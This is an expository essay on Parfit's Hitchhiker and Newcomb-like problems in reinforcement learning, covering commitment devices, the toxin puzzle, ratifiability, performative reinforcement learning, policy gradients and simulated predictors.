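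*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) notes in a footnote that a regular MDP can represent most versions of Newcomb's problem. In these versions, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that her environment fails to predict. A modeller can let the agent choose first and then fill the opaque box at random, with odds that depend on her choice. At 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000.

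This reverses the story's order of events. With an opaque box, the agent sees the same things in either order, because she learns nothing between the forecast and her choice. A causal decision theorist would still object that her choice influences the box in the model but not in the story. The hitchhiker, however, sees the town before she pays. To put her choice before the driver's, the modeller must also put it before she sees the town, so she decides in the desert and only carries out the decision in town. The single early choice therefore fails the third test, as does the device that removes refusal.

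Bell and colleagues exclude unpredictable randomising because it can prevent the driver from forecasting the hitchhiker's action with 90% accuracy. If she pays when a coin lands heads, and nobody can foresee the toss, he can respond only to x, the probability that she pays. Bell and colleagues consider predicting probabilities more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. They represent this kind of prediction with Newcomb-like decision processes, in which transitions may depend directly on the policy.

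### A device that only looks binding

The model's sensor detects the commitment device, not the payment, so the hitchhiker could do better with a counterfeit that produces the same signal but leaves her free to refuse to pay. For example, she might sign a contract under a false name, or one with a penalty that no court will enforce.

| Step in the desert | Chance of rescue | In town | Expected value |
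|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | Refuses | 100,000 |
| Genuine device | 0.9 | Pays | 899,100 − k |
| Counterfeit at the same price | 0.9 | Refuses | 900,000 − k |

The counterfeit device is worth pc more than the genuine one, which is 900 here, so she should be willing to pay up to 900 more for it. A device that imposes only a small fine has some of the same advantage. If refusing to pay the driver costs her 400 and the driver still treats the device as binding, she refuses, pays the fine, and ends up better off than a hitchhiker who keeps her word.

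Parfit raised the same difficulty about character in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001). David Gauthier had held that being trustworthy benefits people because others exclude the untrustworthy from useful agreements. Parfit answers that people would be even better off appearing trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, meaning that others can partly see their real intentions. Gauthier later dropped the claim that deceit was impossible and appealed to the benefits of being able to promise sincerely. Apart from peace of mind and a good conscience, Parfit could not see how sincerity would benefit someone who could get away with insincerity.

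The philosopher David Velleman has argued that a plan to deceive is unstable in a different way. If the hitchhiker imagines how the driver would see her plan, she imagines him seeing through it, so she should give it up. But if he then sees that she has given it up, he will trust her, and the plan might work after all. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, replies that she need not consider the plan from the driver's point of view. An accomplice, such as the friend who forged her contract, could understand and explain the plan without making it collapse.

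If a modeller leaves counterfeits off the list of actions, the advice to buy a genuine device depends on the assumption that the shops don't sell counterfeits. It is more realistic to let the driver examine the device. Let r be the rate at which he rescues hitchhikers with counterfeits. If both devices have the same price, the genuine one is better when rV < p(V − c), or r < 0.8991. This is the original condition for paying, with the rescue rate for counterfeit holders replacing the rate for refusers. It holds even if the driver spots only a small share of forgeries, so buying the genuine device may well be sound practical advice.

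Even with a commitment device, however, the POMDP doesn't represent the dilemma. Suppose the device the driver inspects in the desert leaves the hitchhiker free to refuse to pay in town, and better off if she does. She then refuses under backward induction, and a policy of paying would not have raised her chance of rescue. In an ordinary POMDP, a device can secure the payment only by removing her freedom to refuse or her gain from refusing.

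### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier's proposal needs no commitment device. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her when she chooses. A constrained maximiser, as Darwall (2022) explains, keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when breaking them would benefit her more, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, adds that she keeps them only with people who share this disposition.

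One of Gauthier's examples, adapted from David Hume, has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. One farmer's crops will be ripe in a week and his neighbour's in a fortnight. The neighbour will help with the early harvest only if he expects help with his own. Once the early crops are in, the first farmer would only lose by returning the favour, so if he is a straightforward maximiser and his neighbour can tell, he harvests alone.

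If the driver reads a hitchhiker's disposition with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, being a constrained maximiser is worth 899,100 and being a straightforward one is worth 100,000. A commitment device that costs nothing gives the same values. But the constrained maximiser is still able to refuse when she arrives in town, and she pays even though refusing would leave her 1,000 richer. Her case passes all four tests if her disposition governs what she does.

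Her conduct still cannot be optimal in a POMDP with the same payoffs, because backward induction selects refusing to pay in town whatever disposition the state records. Gauthier therefore changes the standard for rational action. On his view, a person should maximise in choosing her dispositions, and an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for her to have. Darwall points out that this is a strong conclusion, since Gauthier claims that constrained maximisation is the correct theory as well as the one people would do well to accept.

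Parfit accepts that it can be rational to give oneself a useful disposition, but he denies that acting on it must then be rational too. He argues that a belief that certain acts are rational could be useful without being true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the beliefs would still be false.

His main counterexample is set on a desert island. You are disposed to carry out your threats, so I make myself disposed to ignore threats, which is the only way to avoid becoming your slave. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for me to refuse and die, since I had good reason to acquire the disposition.

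Gauthier retreated to requiring that the disposition still seem, in hindsight, to have made one's life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had already saved my life once, which made dying over a coconut rational again. He suggested a narrower rule, on which acting from a disposition is rational only while having it is in one's interests. That rule handles the coconut case but creates a problem for Gauthier with the hitchhiker. Her disposition to pay has already saved her life by the time she reaches town, and from then on it can only cost her 1,000. If she could drop it there, the narrower rule would require her to refuse. Gauthier therefore needs the broader rule to make paying rational, but that rule also makes it rational to be blown up over a coconut.

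Parfit allows that loyalty to a past benefit sounds more reasonable for promises than for threats. He also argues that the acts themselves bring no benefit. He thinks the disposition to pay gets the hitchhiker the ride, and the payment is an unwelcome side effect. This is most convincing if the driver judges character and the character might lapse later. Greene objects to describing the driver this way, because beliefs, dispositions and intentions can all change, and the driver cares about them only as evidence of whether he will get his money. If the driver predicts conduct reliably, a disposition likely to lapse in town would give the hitchhiker a lower chance of rescue than a lasting one. Parfit can still reply that the ride is over by the time the hitchhiker pays.

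### Frank's blushing hitchhiker

The economist Robert Frank proposed emotions as both the commitment device and the signal. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that blushing may reveal a lie, but a reputation for blushing is a great advantage where people need to trust one another. His model explains tastes by how they commit people to actions that will later look unattractive. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the later book version, in which guilt can stop a person from cheating when a dispassionate calculation favours it, and anger can make her punish a cheat even when doing so leaves her worse off.

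For the hitchhiker, guilt can work as a fine for refusing to pay. If refusing would make her feel as bad as losing 1,500, she pays, and a driver who knows that she blushes can tell in the desert that she will. Guilt equivalent to losing only 600 would not be enough. Frank's version has an advantage over a paper contract because people have little control over blushing, so the signal is hard to fake. Someone who could blush at will would be back to the 900,000 in the table.

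Whether such a hitchhiker still faces Parfit's dilemma depends on how the guilt affects her decision. If she counts the bad feeling as a disutility, the fourth test fails, and even a causal decision theorist would pay. Greene points out that the driver would still reward her. He takes this to refute the complaint that the driver rewards irrationality, since the driver doesn't care why she pays.

If guilt instead makes her pay even though refusing would leave her better off, counting her feelings, her choice needs a different justification. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory, especially as he later revised it, amounts to a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation and is open to the same criticisms. Frank could perhaps accept that as a problem about rationality and still be right about how people behave, since emotions may make them keep their bargains whether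 or not doing so is rational.

### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to her plan without a device or a troubled conscience. On Greene's account of McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), she works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve. A resolute hitchhiker sees in the desert that paying is the best plan, and in town she pays because that was the plan, without spending k on a device. Andreou points out that if rational people can be resolute in this way, paying to penalise or eliminate the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout.

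But a resolution has to come before the forecast, and Greene objects that some people have no chance to make one in time. Suppose the driver finds the hitchhiker unconscious, judges from her diary that she would pay, takes her to town, and tells her so when she wakes up. She has made no resolution, so on McClennen's theory, as Greene describes it, she may refuse to pay, and a driver who can foresee that will leave such people where they are. Greene therefore drops the requirement of an actual resolution. His hitchhiker follows the plan that would have been best from the beginning, before anyone had made a forecast about her.

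He puts the evaluation that far back because forecasts can overlap. In one of his examples, a psychologist awards $1,000,000 to people she expects to turn down $1,000, but an earlier psychologist has already awarded $1,000,000,000 to people she expected to accept the $1,000. Turning down the $1,000 looks best when judged between the two forecasts, but accepting it looks best when judged before both. A rule of following any plan that was once the best would therefore give contradictory advice.

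*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises the more basic question of whether a rational person can form the resolution at all. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money is in your account hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink.

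Your son suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a contract giving everything you own to your least favourite political party. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the agreement rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. You then have to try to intend something you know you will have no reason to do. Kavka thinks you will fail, or at least find it extremely difficult. He holds that reasons for action constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs, so wanting the reward for an intention isn't enough to produce one.

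The puzzle applies directly to the single early choice. That model lists "pay" among the hitchhiker's options in the desert, but with no device to hold her to it, choosing "pay" there can only mean intending to pay. Wapner (2024) encounters this problem with an explicit model in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*. He replaces the perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector, and puts the current accuracy of such machines at between 70% and 80% for both true and false statements. At 75%, a hitchhiker who truthfully told the driver that she would pay could expect 749,250, and one who lied about it could expect 250,000. The honest intention has a much higher expected value, but Wapner concludes that the course his model favours is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

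Kavka's argument also applies to a hitchhiker who tries to fake an intention to pay. He says that if you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not now intend to drink the toxin. Likewise, a hitchhiker who plans to refuse does not intend to pay, so she cannot fool a driver who reads intentions accurately. But a straightforward maximiser who foresees her own refusal cannot form a real intention to pay either.

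Kavka holds that reasons to act are features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. A defender of resolute choice can object that a resolute person also gives weight to having settled on a plan that was worth adopting. She can intend to drink because she expects to follow through, and she follows through because she settled on the plan. This reasoning is circular but consistent. Someone who knows she will reconsider when the time comes has no such expectation. Kavka's argument seems to show that such a person cannot form the intention, but not that no rational person could.

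Greene instead answers that the billionaire and the driver reward different things. The billionaire pays for an intention, so a straightforward maximiser would ideally have it at midnight and drop it afterwards. Greene thinks such a person is as likely as anyone to collect the million. This assumes she can choose to have the intention, which Kavka disputes. Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, treats the puzzle as raising hard questions about intending itself.

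Greene also changes the puzzle so that the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that you will drink. Forming the intention and then dropping it no longer works, because his prediction already allows for that, and people who would not drink usually don't get the money. The driver in the desert makes the same kind of prediction, so he might even pick up a hitchhiker who expects to refuse to pay, if he thought she would change her mind on the way.

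## Letting the world respond to the agent's policy

A modeller can use Bell and colleagues' Newcomb-like decision processes to represent a driver who predicts what the hitchhiker will do. These are Markov decision processes with finite sets of states and actions and bounded rewards, except that transitions and rewards can depend on the agent's policy.

The definition doesn't specify how the policy affects the world. People may have watched the agent before or read its source code. Or the environment may simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour, as Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues propose in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*.

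### The hitchhiker as a Newcomb-like decision process

In this model, the hitchhiker's policy is to pay in town with probability x, and her chance of reaching town depends directly on x, so she needs no device or disposition. As before, she receives a reward of V for reaching town.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Hail the car | Town with probability q + (p − q)x, otherwise left behind |
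| Town | Pay | Reward of −c, end |
| Town | Refuse | Reward of 0, end |
| Left behind | None | Reward of 0, end |

A policy that pays with probability x is therefore worth

J(x) = [q + (p − q)x] × (V − cx).

At x = 1 this equals p(V − c), and at x = 0 it equals qV. If the driver is 99% accurate, those values are again 989,010 and 10,000. The disposition model had a similar formula, but its chance of rescue did not depend on x.

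This model passes all four tests. The driver decides before the hitchhiker reaches town, and his decision varies with what she will do there. She can still refuse when she arrives, and refusing is worth c more to her. A hitchhiker who always refuses can't have the same chance of a ride as one who pays, because the same x governs both the driver's decision and her own. But the modeller has assumed this link, and nothing in the model explains how the driver knows x.

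### When randomising beats always paying

Suppose the driver reads the hitchhiker's probabilities perfectly, so that p = 1 and q = 0, but cannot foresee how a coin the hitchhiker tosses in town will land. If the ride is worth only 1,500 to her and still costs 1,000, then J(x) = x(1,500 − 1,000x), which is highest at x = 0.75. Paying three times out of four earns her 562.5 on average, compared with 500 for always paying. The driver gives her a ride with probability 0.75, and she then refuses to pay a quarter of the time, so she gets a free ride in 18.75% of encounters.

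If the driver could foresee how the coin lands, he would rescue her only when she was going to pay, and the same policy would earn 0.75 × 500 = 375. For any p and q, she earns (p − q)c × x(1 − x) more with a driver who predicts her probability of paying than with one who predicts her action. The difference is 187.5 here, and zero if she always pays or always refuses.

Setting the slope of J to zero gives the best policy in general:

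x = V/(2c) − q/[2(p − q)],

as long as p exceeds q and the result lies between 0 and 1. With a perfect reader, randomising helps only if the ride is worth less than twice its price. At the usual stakes the formula gives x = 500, which is far above 1, so she should always pay.

Randomising can be more profitable when the driver predicts more carefully. Suppose the driver draws three independent samples of what the hitchhiker would do in town and goes with the majority. The hitchhiker's chance of rescue becomes 3x² − 2x³, and at the lower stakes the best policy is still x = 0.75. It now earns 632.8, because the majority vote turns a 0.75 chance of paying into about a 0.84 chance of a ride.

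A strict cut-off can leave her with no best policy. If the driver rescues exactly those hitchhikers whose x is greater than 0.9, she wants x to be as close to 0.9 as possible without reaching it, so any policy she picks could be slightly improved. Bell and colleagues avoid this problem by working mainly with continuous processes, in which small changes in the policy cause only small changes in transitions and rewards. They show that such a process always has an optimal policy for a given starting distribution. They also think continuity is realistic, because an observer who can't extract exact probabilities from a program can still estimate them by sampling.

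### The failure of backward induction

Backward induction relies on the Bellman optimality equation. According to this equation, a state's value under the best policy is the highest value of any action available there, counting the action's immediate reward and the discounted value of the states that may follow. In town, paying is worth −c and refusing is worth 0, so a hitchhiker who follows the equation refuses. This policy is worth 10,000 in the desert. The best policy is worth 989,010, but it violates the equation in town by paying, which is worth 1,000 less than refusing.

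In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state. In a Newcomb-like process, the best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start. Suppose the driver reads policies perfectly, and the hitchhiker starts in the desert with probability w. Otherwise she starts in town, where she faces the same request to pay but never needed a ride. She cannot tell afterwards which way she came, so one value of x covers both cases. Always paying is worth

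w(V − c) − (1 − w)c = wV − c,

and always refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore better when w exceeds c/V, or 0.001.

The ex ante judgement uses w = 1 and the ex post judgement uses w = 0, so they lead to different policies for the same process. To find the best policy from the desert, a planner must compare whole policies from that point.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues mainly study value-based learners, which estimate the future reward from each action in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They use ratifiability, a concept from decision theory, to describe the policies such learners can converge to. A policy is strongly ratifiable in a state if every action it takes there is best given that the agent follows that policy.

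In town, paying is worth −1,000 and refusing is worth 0 whatever x is, because the driver has already responded to x. Refusing is therefore the only strongly ratifiable choice there. A weaker version of the condition requires only that all the actions a policy might take in a state have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this version, including always paying, but paying three times out of four does not, even though it is the best policy at the lower stakes.

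Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous Newcomb-like process has a strongly ratifiable policy. Their result does not guarantee how good that policy is. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the strongly ratifiable policy is worth 10,000.

They then prove that, under two conditions, any policy a value-based learner converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner visits infinitely often. First, the learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning that its probability of taking an action it rates as best, or very nearly best, approaches one. Second, its value estimates must be accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under that policy.

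Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, all standard update rules, meet the accuracy condition in continuous processes if the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates. With q = 0.01, even a refuser reaches town in 1% of encounters, so a hitchhiker who learns this way and keeps exploring can only converge to refusing.

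If the estimates are accurate only for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often, its limiting policy need only be weakly ratifiable. A learner could then settle on paying because it stopped exploring refusal while it still underestimated refusal's value. It would do well because of an error that further exploration would have corrected.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, you choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts you will be. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small share ε of the time when it chooses at random, so it never mixes evenly and cannot converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners, which choose better-rated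 actions more often and gradually become greedier, fail to converge. The only ratifiable policy there is again an even mixture, but a learner close to it tends to move away.

Bell and colleagues' experiments suggest that the speed of learning matters too. In a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found it over 5,000 rounds if they became greedy slowly enough. ε-greedy learners also played rock-paper-scissors, with a heavy penalty for losing, against an opponent who copied their probabilities. They kept switching actions, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners don't converge in this game either.

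Convergence is less of a problem for the hitchhiker. Once she is in town, refusing to pay is better whatever her policy is, so she consistently estimates a higher value for refusing. A learner that acts on these estimates loses most of its rides.

### Learning with fewer and fewer rides

Suppose the hitchhiker survives being left behind and gets stranded many times, and each time she meets a driver who reads her current policy perfectly. She learns by the ε-greedy method and explores 10% of the time. She has correctly learned that refusing is worth more once she is in town, so she pays only when she explores. So x is 0.1, and the drivers rescue her a tenth of the time. Her average payoff is 99,990, compared with 999,000 for always paying.

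In an ordinary MDP, a learner that has found the best action gains by exploring less. Here, cutting exploration from 10% to 1% reduces the hitchhiker's average payoff to about 10,000, since she gets rides only because she occasionally pays, which she regards as a mistake.

She cannot see the problem in her records. She has one action in the desert, hailing the car, so when rides become rarer she lowers her estimate of the value of hailing. In town she compares −1,000 with 0. She never compares what happens in the desert under different values of x.

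She can also stop getting evidence about paying. To observe a payment, she must get a ride and then explore, and each happens with probability ε. If ε in encounter n is 1/n, the expected number of rides grows without limit, but the expected number of payments is the sum of 1/n², which is only about 1.6. She would then pay only finitely often, which violates the condition that she try every action infinitely often. If ε falls more slowly, as 1/√n, the expected number of payments also grows without limit.

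Standard reinforcement learning does better when each choice comes before its reward. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave simple learners a version of Newcomb's problem in which an underwater robot can repair a leak or leave it. The payoffs favour repairing if the prediction matches the robot's choice more than 75% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, a SARSA learner came to repair the leak when prediction accuracy was very high and to leave it when accuracy was very low. When accuracy was close to 75%, it chose more or less at random.

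The robot's task has no states, and each payoff already reflects how well the prediction matched the choice just made. Averaging the past payoffs for each action is therefore enough to find the better action. But the hitchhiker gets her ride before she chooses in town, so the later rewards she records for paying include the cost but not the ride.

When the box is closed, a learner may do fairly well even against a predictor that reads its policy. In Bell and colleagues' formal version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gives a reward of 10 or 0, and two-boxing gives 15 or 5. The chance of the higher reward equals the policy's probability of one-boxing. Suppose an ε-greedy learner keeps a running average of the rewards for each action, explores very rarely and starts out one-boxing. Its average for one-boxing stays near 10. When it explores by two-boxing, it usually gets 15, which can push its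 average for two-boxing above 10 and make it switch. It then mostly gets 5 for two-boxing, which lowers that average until it switches back.

The average for two-boxing stays near 10 if the learner deliberately two-boxes about as often as it does so by exploring. It therefore keeps one-boxing most of the time, though its policy never settles. A learner that starts out two-boxing can keep two-boxing, since occasional one-boxing then yields almost nothing. The hitchhiker has no such cycle, because once she is in town, refusing to pay yields 1,000 more than paying, regardless of how she has been behaving.

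### Stuck exploration

If the drivers foresee the hitchhiker's exact choice, exploration can stop altogether, which is called stuck exploration. Suppose she normally pays, but plans to refuse on her next visit to town to find out what happens. A driver with perfect foresight leaves her behind. Since she hasn't visited town, she still has the same plan when the next driver arrives, and that driver leaves her too. She never carries out the experiment or gets another ride.

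She can avoid the trap by limiting the experiment to one particular encounter. If she plans to refuse to pay only in the fifth, she loses that ride but can get one in the sixth. She still never observes herself refusing in town, so her records contain rides that ended in payment and one lost ride on the day she had planned to refuse. If she reasons evidentially and remembers her plans, she could infer from enough such days that the drivers are predicting her. A learner that updates its estimates only for the states and actions it experiences lowers its estimate of the value of hailing after the lost ride.

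Such a learner's behavior in town then depends on a starting estimate that it never tests. Suppose it explores 10% of the time at random. If its starting estimate for refusing is 0 and it has learned that paying costs 1,000, it prefers to refuse, and the drivers rescue it only when exploration is about to make it pay. If its starting estimate for refusing is −5,000, it prefers to pay and gets a ride 90% of the time. In either case, it can't correct the estimate, because it never reaches town when it is going to refuse.

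### The missing term in the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's probabilities in whatever direction appears to raise the expected reward, without having to choose actions by comparing estimates. This resembles choosing a policy ex ante, which has led to the claim that these methods already choose like agents who committed in advance. Whether the claim holds for the hitchhiker depends on how she estimates the gradient and on what the driver reads.

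If the driver reads her probabilities, the slope of J is

J′(x) = (p − q)(V − cx) − c[q + (p − q)x].

The positive part, the rescue term, is the value of the extra rides she gets by paying more often. The negative part, the payment term, is the cost of paying more often once she reaches town.

The ordinary estimator weights each episode's total reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. For paying this derivative is 1/x, and for refusing it is −1/(1 − x). Given that she reaches town, the average is

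x × (V − c)/x − (1 − x) × V/(1 − x) = −c.

Multiplying by her chance of rescue gives only the payment term. The value of the ride, V, is included in every total, but it cancels because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The estimator omits the rescue term because it holds the driver's behaviour fixed. At 99% accuracy and x = 0.5, the true slope is 979,010, but the ordinary estimate averages −500, so the learner becomes less likely to pay.

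Bell and colleagues describe a similar mistake with autonomous cars. Suppose that in a trial, a car drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others, and nobody else on the road knows which day it is. Careful driving may look well worth the extra travel time. But if the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than they did on careful days in the trial. The trial varied the car's actions without letting other drivers respond to its policy.

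The claim about pre-commitment holds up better if the driver foresees the action itself, as he could if he knew the random numbers the hitchhiker would use. She then reaches town and pays with probability px, and reaches town and refuses with probability q(1 − x). With total rewards, the ordinary estimator averages p(V − c) − qV. This is the true slope, and it is positive exactly when paying is the better plan.

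Even then, the learner drifts back towards refusing if the implementation credits an action only with the rewards that come after it, as many do to reduce noise. This doesn't change the average gradient in an ordinary MDP, but here it removes the reward for arriving in town and leaves an average credited reward of −pc.

### Performative reinforcement learning

The same missing term appears in a separate line of research that began with concerns about deployed systems such as recommenders. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments whose rewards and transitions change with the deployed policy. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it. It is performatively stable if the agent could not earn more by switching to another policy while the environment stayed as the first policy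 had made it.

For the hitchhiker, always paying is optimal but unstable. If the driver keeps rescuing her 99% of the time, she can raise her expected payoff from 989,010 to 990,000 by refusing. Always refusing is stable, but its expected payoff is 10,000 once the driver has responded to it. Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

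Mandal and colleagues give a smaller example with one state and two actions. The first action earns ½ − εθ and the second earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number and θ is the probability of taking the first action. Always taking the second action is stable and earns ½ per step. The optimal policy takes the first action a quarter of the time and earns ½ + ε/8 per step. As in the hitchhiker problem with lower stakes, the optimal policy randomises, and an agent that treated the rewards as fixed would abandon it.

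Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable policy if the environment changes little enough in response to the policy and a penalty term keeps each round's solution from changing too sharply. Without the penalty, a hitchhiker who starts out paying can switch to refusing after one round. She trains on encounters in which drivers rescued her 99% of the time, so she concludes that refusing will earn 990,000. Once she refuses, the drivers adjust and she earns 10,000. Further retraining doesn't change her policy, because refusing still looks best.

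Ordinary gradient methods have the same tendency. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a policy is locally stable exactly when it is a stationary point of the gradient computed with its environment held fixed. He measures local instability by the most the agent could appear to gain by changing her actions, with each state weighted by how often she visits it now. For the hitchhiker, this is her chance of rescue times cx. At 99% accuracy, it is 990 if she always pays and zero if she always refuses.

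Mandal gives a learning rule that drives this measure to zero however the environment responds, provided the agent can deploy a mixture of policies. He shows that in other problems a locally stable mixture can be far from stable against larger changes. For the hitchhiker, though, refusing to pay is stable in both senses, and she would do badly if she learned to refuse.

His mixtures also differ from a single policy that randomises in town. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. At the lower stakes, a hitchhiker who draws "always pay" three times out of four and "always refuse" otherwise earns 375 from a perfect reader. To earn 562.5, she has to wait until she reaches town to randomise.

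### Recovering the missing term

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing effects to the gradient directly. Its formula has the usual term for the agent's actions, plus terms for how the policy changes transitions and rewards. The hitchhiker's rewards don't depend on x, so her only extra term is the transition term, which equals the rescue term.

They also divide the difference in expected value between two policies into the effect of acting differently in the old environment and the effect of changing the environment. Suppose the hitchhiker switches from always refusing to always paying. If the driver still treated her as a refuser, she would reach town 1% of the time, and paying there would cost her 10 on average. The change in the driver's behaviour adds 0.98 × 999,000 = 979,020, for a total difference of 979,010.

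The transition term needs a weight that depends on what actually happened after the action. The exact advantage of an action is how much better it is on average than the policy's usual behaviour. It already averages over what happens next, so using it as the weight would make the transition term zero. Hailing the car has no advantage anyway, because it is the hitchhiker's only action in the desert. Basu and colleagues state their theorem with the advantage, but their algorithm estimates it as the observed return minus a baseline. This estimate depends on whether the hitchhiker gets a ride, so it preserves the term.

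In gridworld experiments, the method reached a return of about 18, averaged over 20 runs, while repeated retraining stayed near zero. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Even in a particularly favourable class of environments, it allows a shortfall as large as the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a maximum reward of 1,000,000, that shortfall would exceed the whole difference between paying and refusing.

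The method also requires the learner to know or estimate how the driver's behaviour depends on x. Chen and Huang avoid this requirement by changing the policy slightly in opposite directions and comparing the returns. Suppose the hitchhiker tries x = 0.4 and then x = 0.6, and a 99% accurate driver reads each policy before deciding. Her expected payoffs are 401,839.2 and 597,641.2. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 979,010, the true slope at x = 0.5. She does not need to know p or q, but she needs enough encounters at each setting to average out luck, and the drivers have to notice every change.

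Their proof that this approach finds the optimal policy assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. A hitchhiker who always refuses never reaches town if q = 0, so the assumption fails in the case where she most needs to learn. Comparing policies still works in this small model, because raising x from 0 to 0.1 increases her expected payoff from 0 to 99,990. The proof also requires a strong enough bonus for random behaviour, and that bonus could change the policy the learner is looking for.

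### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

An agent that already knows how the predictor works can compare policies directly, without computing a gradient. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent on Newcomb's problem. The infra-Bayesian agent ranks policies by the value each guarantees across a set of possible models.

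In their version, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. Let x now be the probability of one-boxing and a the predictor's accuracy. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability 1 − a + (2a − 1)x, so a policy is worth

10 × [1 − a + (2a − 1)x] + 1 − x.

This rises with x if 10(2a − 1) > 1, or a > 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy is equally good. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

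Except at that point, the best policy never randomises, because one-boxing gives up the extra 1 whatever the opaque box contains. The hitchhiker pays only if she gets a ride, so her expected payment depends on her chance of rescue as well as on x. At the same ten-to-one stakes, she should sometimes pay once the driver's accuracy passes about 0.524, and always pay once it reaches about 0.529.

When the predictor is good, the agent does better than a causal reasoner, who always two-boxes. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential reasoner would also one-box above the threshold, but they argue that she does so without modelling the causal structure correctly. The agent's success in this test seems to come mainly from letting the prediction depend on the policy, since with a single known model the guaranteed value is just the ordinary expected value.

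The agent also had the complete reward table and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues note. It therefore avoided the difficulties that Bell and colleagues found for agents that estimate the values of actions from experience. Its decision problem had no states, so it never had to act after seeing the result of the prediction. Parfit's Hitchhiker would require a version of the agent that can plan over several steps, which Aryal and colleagues leave to future work.

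## The driver's prediction as a simulated copy of the agent

Newcomb-like decision processes let the rescue depend on x but leave open how the driver learns about x. He could run a copy of the hitchhiker in a simulated town and rescue her if the copy pays. The copy's payment comes before the rescue, so it can affect the rescue through ordinary transitions, as any earlier action affects a later state. However, the agent can't distinguish every state, because neither the copy nor the real hitchhiker can tell which of the two she is.

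### Two towns behind one observation

The process starts in the simulated town, while the real hitchhiker is still in the desert.

| State | Observation | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | Town | Pay | Real town, reward of V |
| Simulated town | Town | Refuse | Left behind, reward of 0, end |
| Real town | Town | Pay | Reward of −c, end |
| Real town | Town | Refuse | Reward of 0, end |

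The copy pays with simulated money, so only the real payment costs c. Every transition and reward depends on the current state and action alone, which makes this a standard POMDP. The unusual part is a restriction to memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation and ignore everything before it. Both towns look the same, so a memoryless policy pays with the same probability x in each. If the two choices are independent random draws, the copy secures the ride with probability x, and the real hitchhiker then gets V and pays c with probability x. The policy is worth

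x(V − cx).

This is J(x) for a driver who reads x perfectly, with p = 1 and q = 0. Always paying is worth 999,000, and always refusing is worth 0.

Without the restriction, a hitchhiker who remembered the simulation, or who could count how often she had seen the town, would pay the first time, refuse the second, and receive the full 1,000,000. An ordinary POMDP solver would find this plan because such solvers let the policy depend on the whole history. But the plan works only if the hitchhiker can tell when she is in the driver's simulation.

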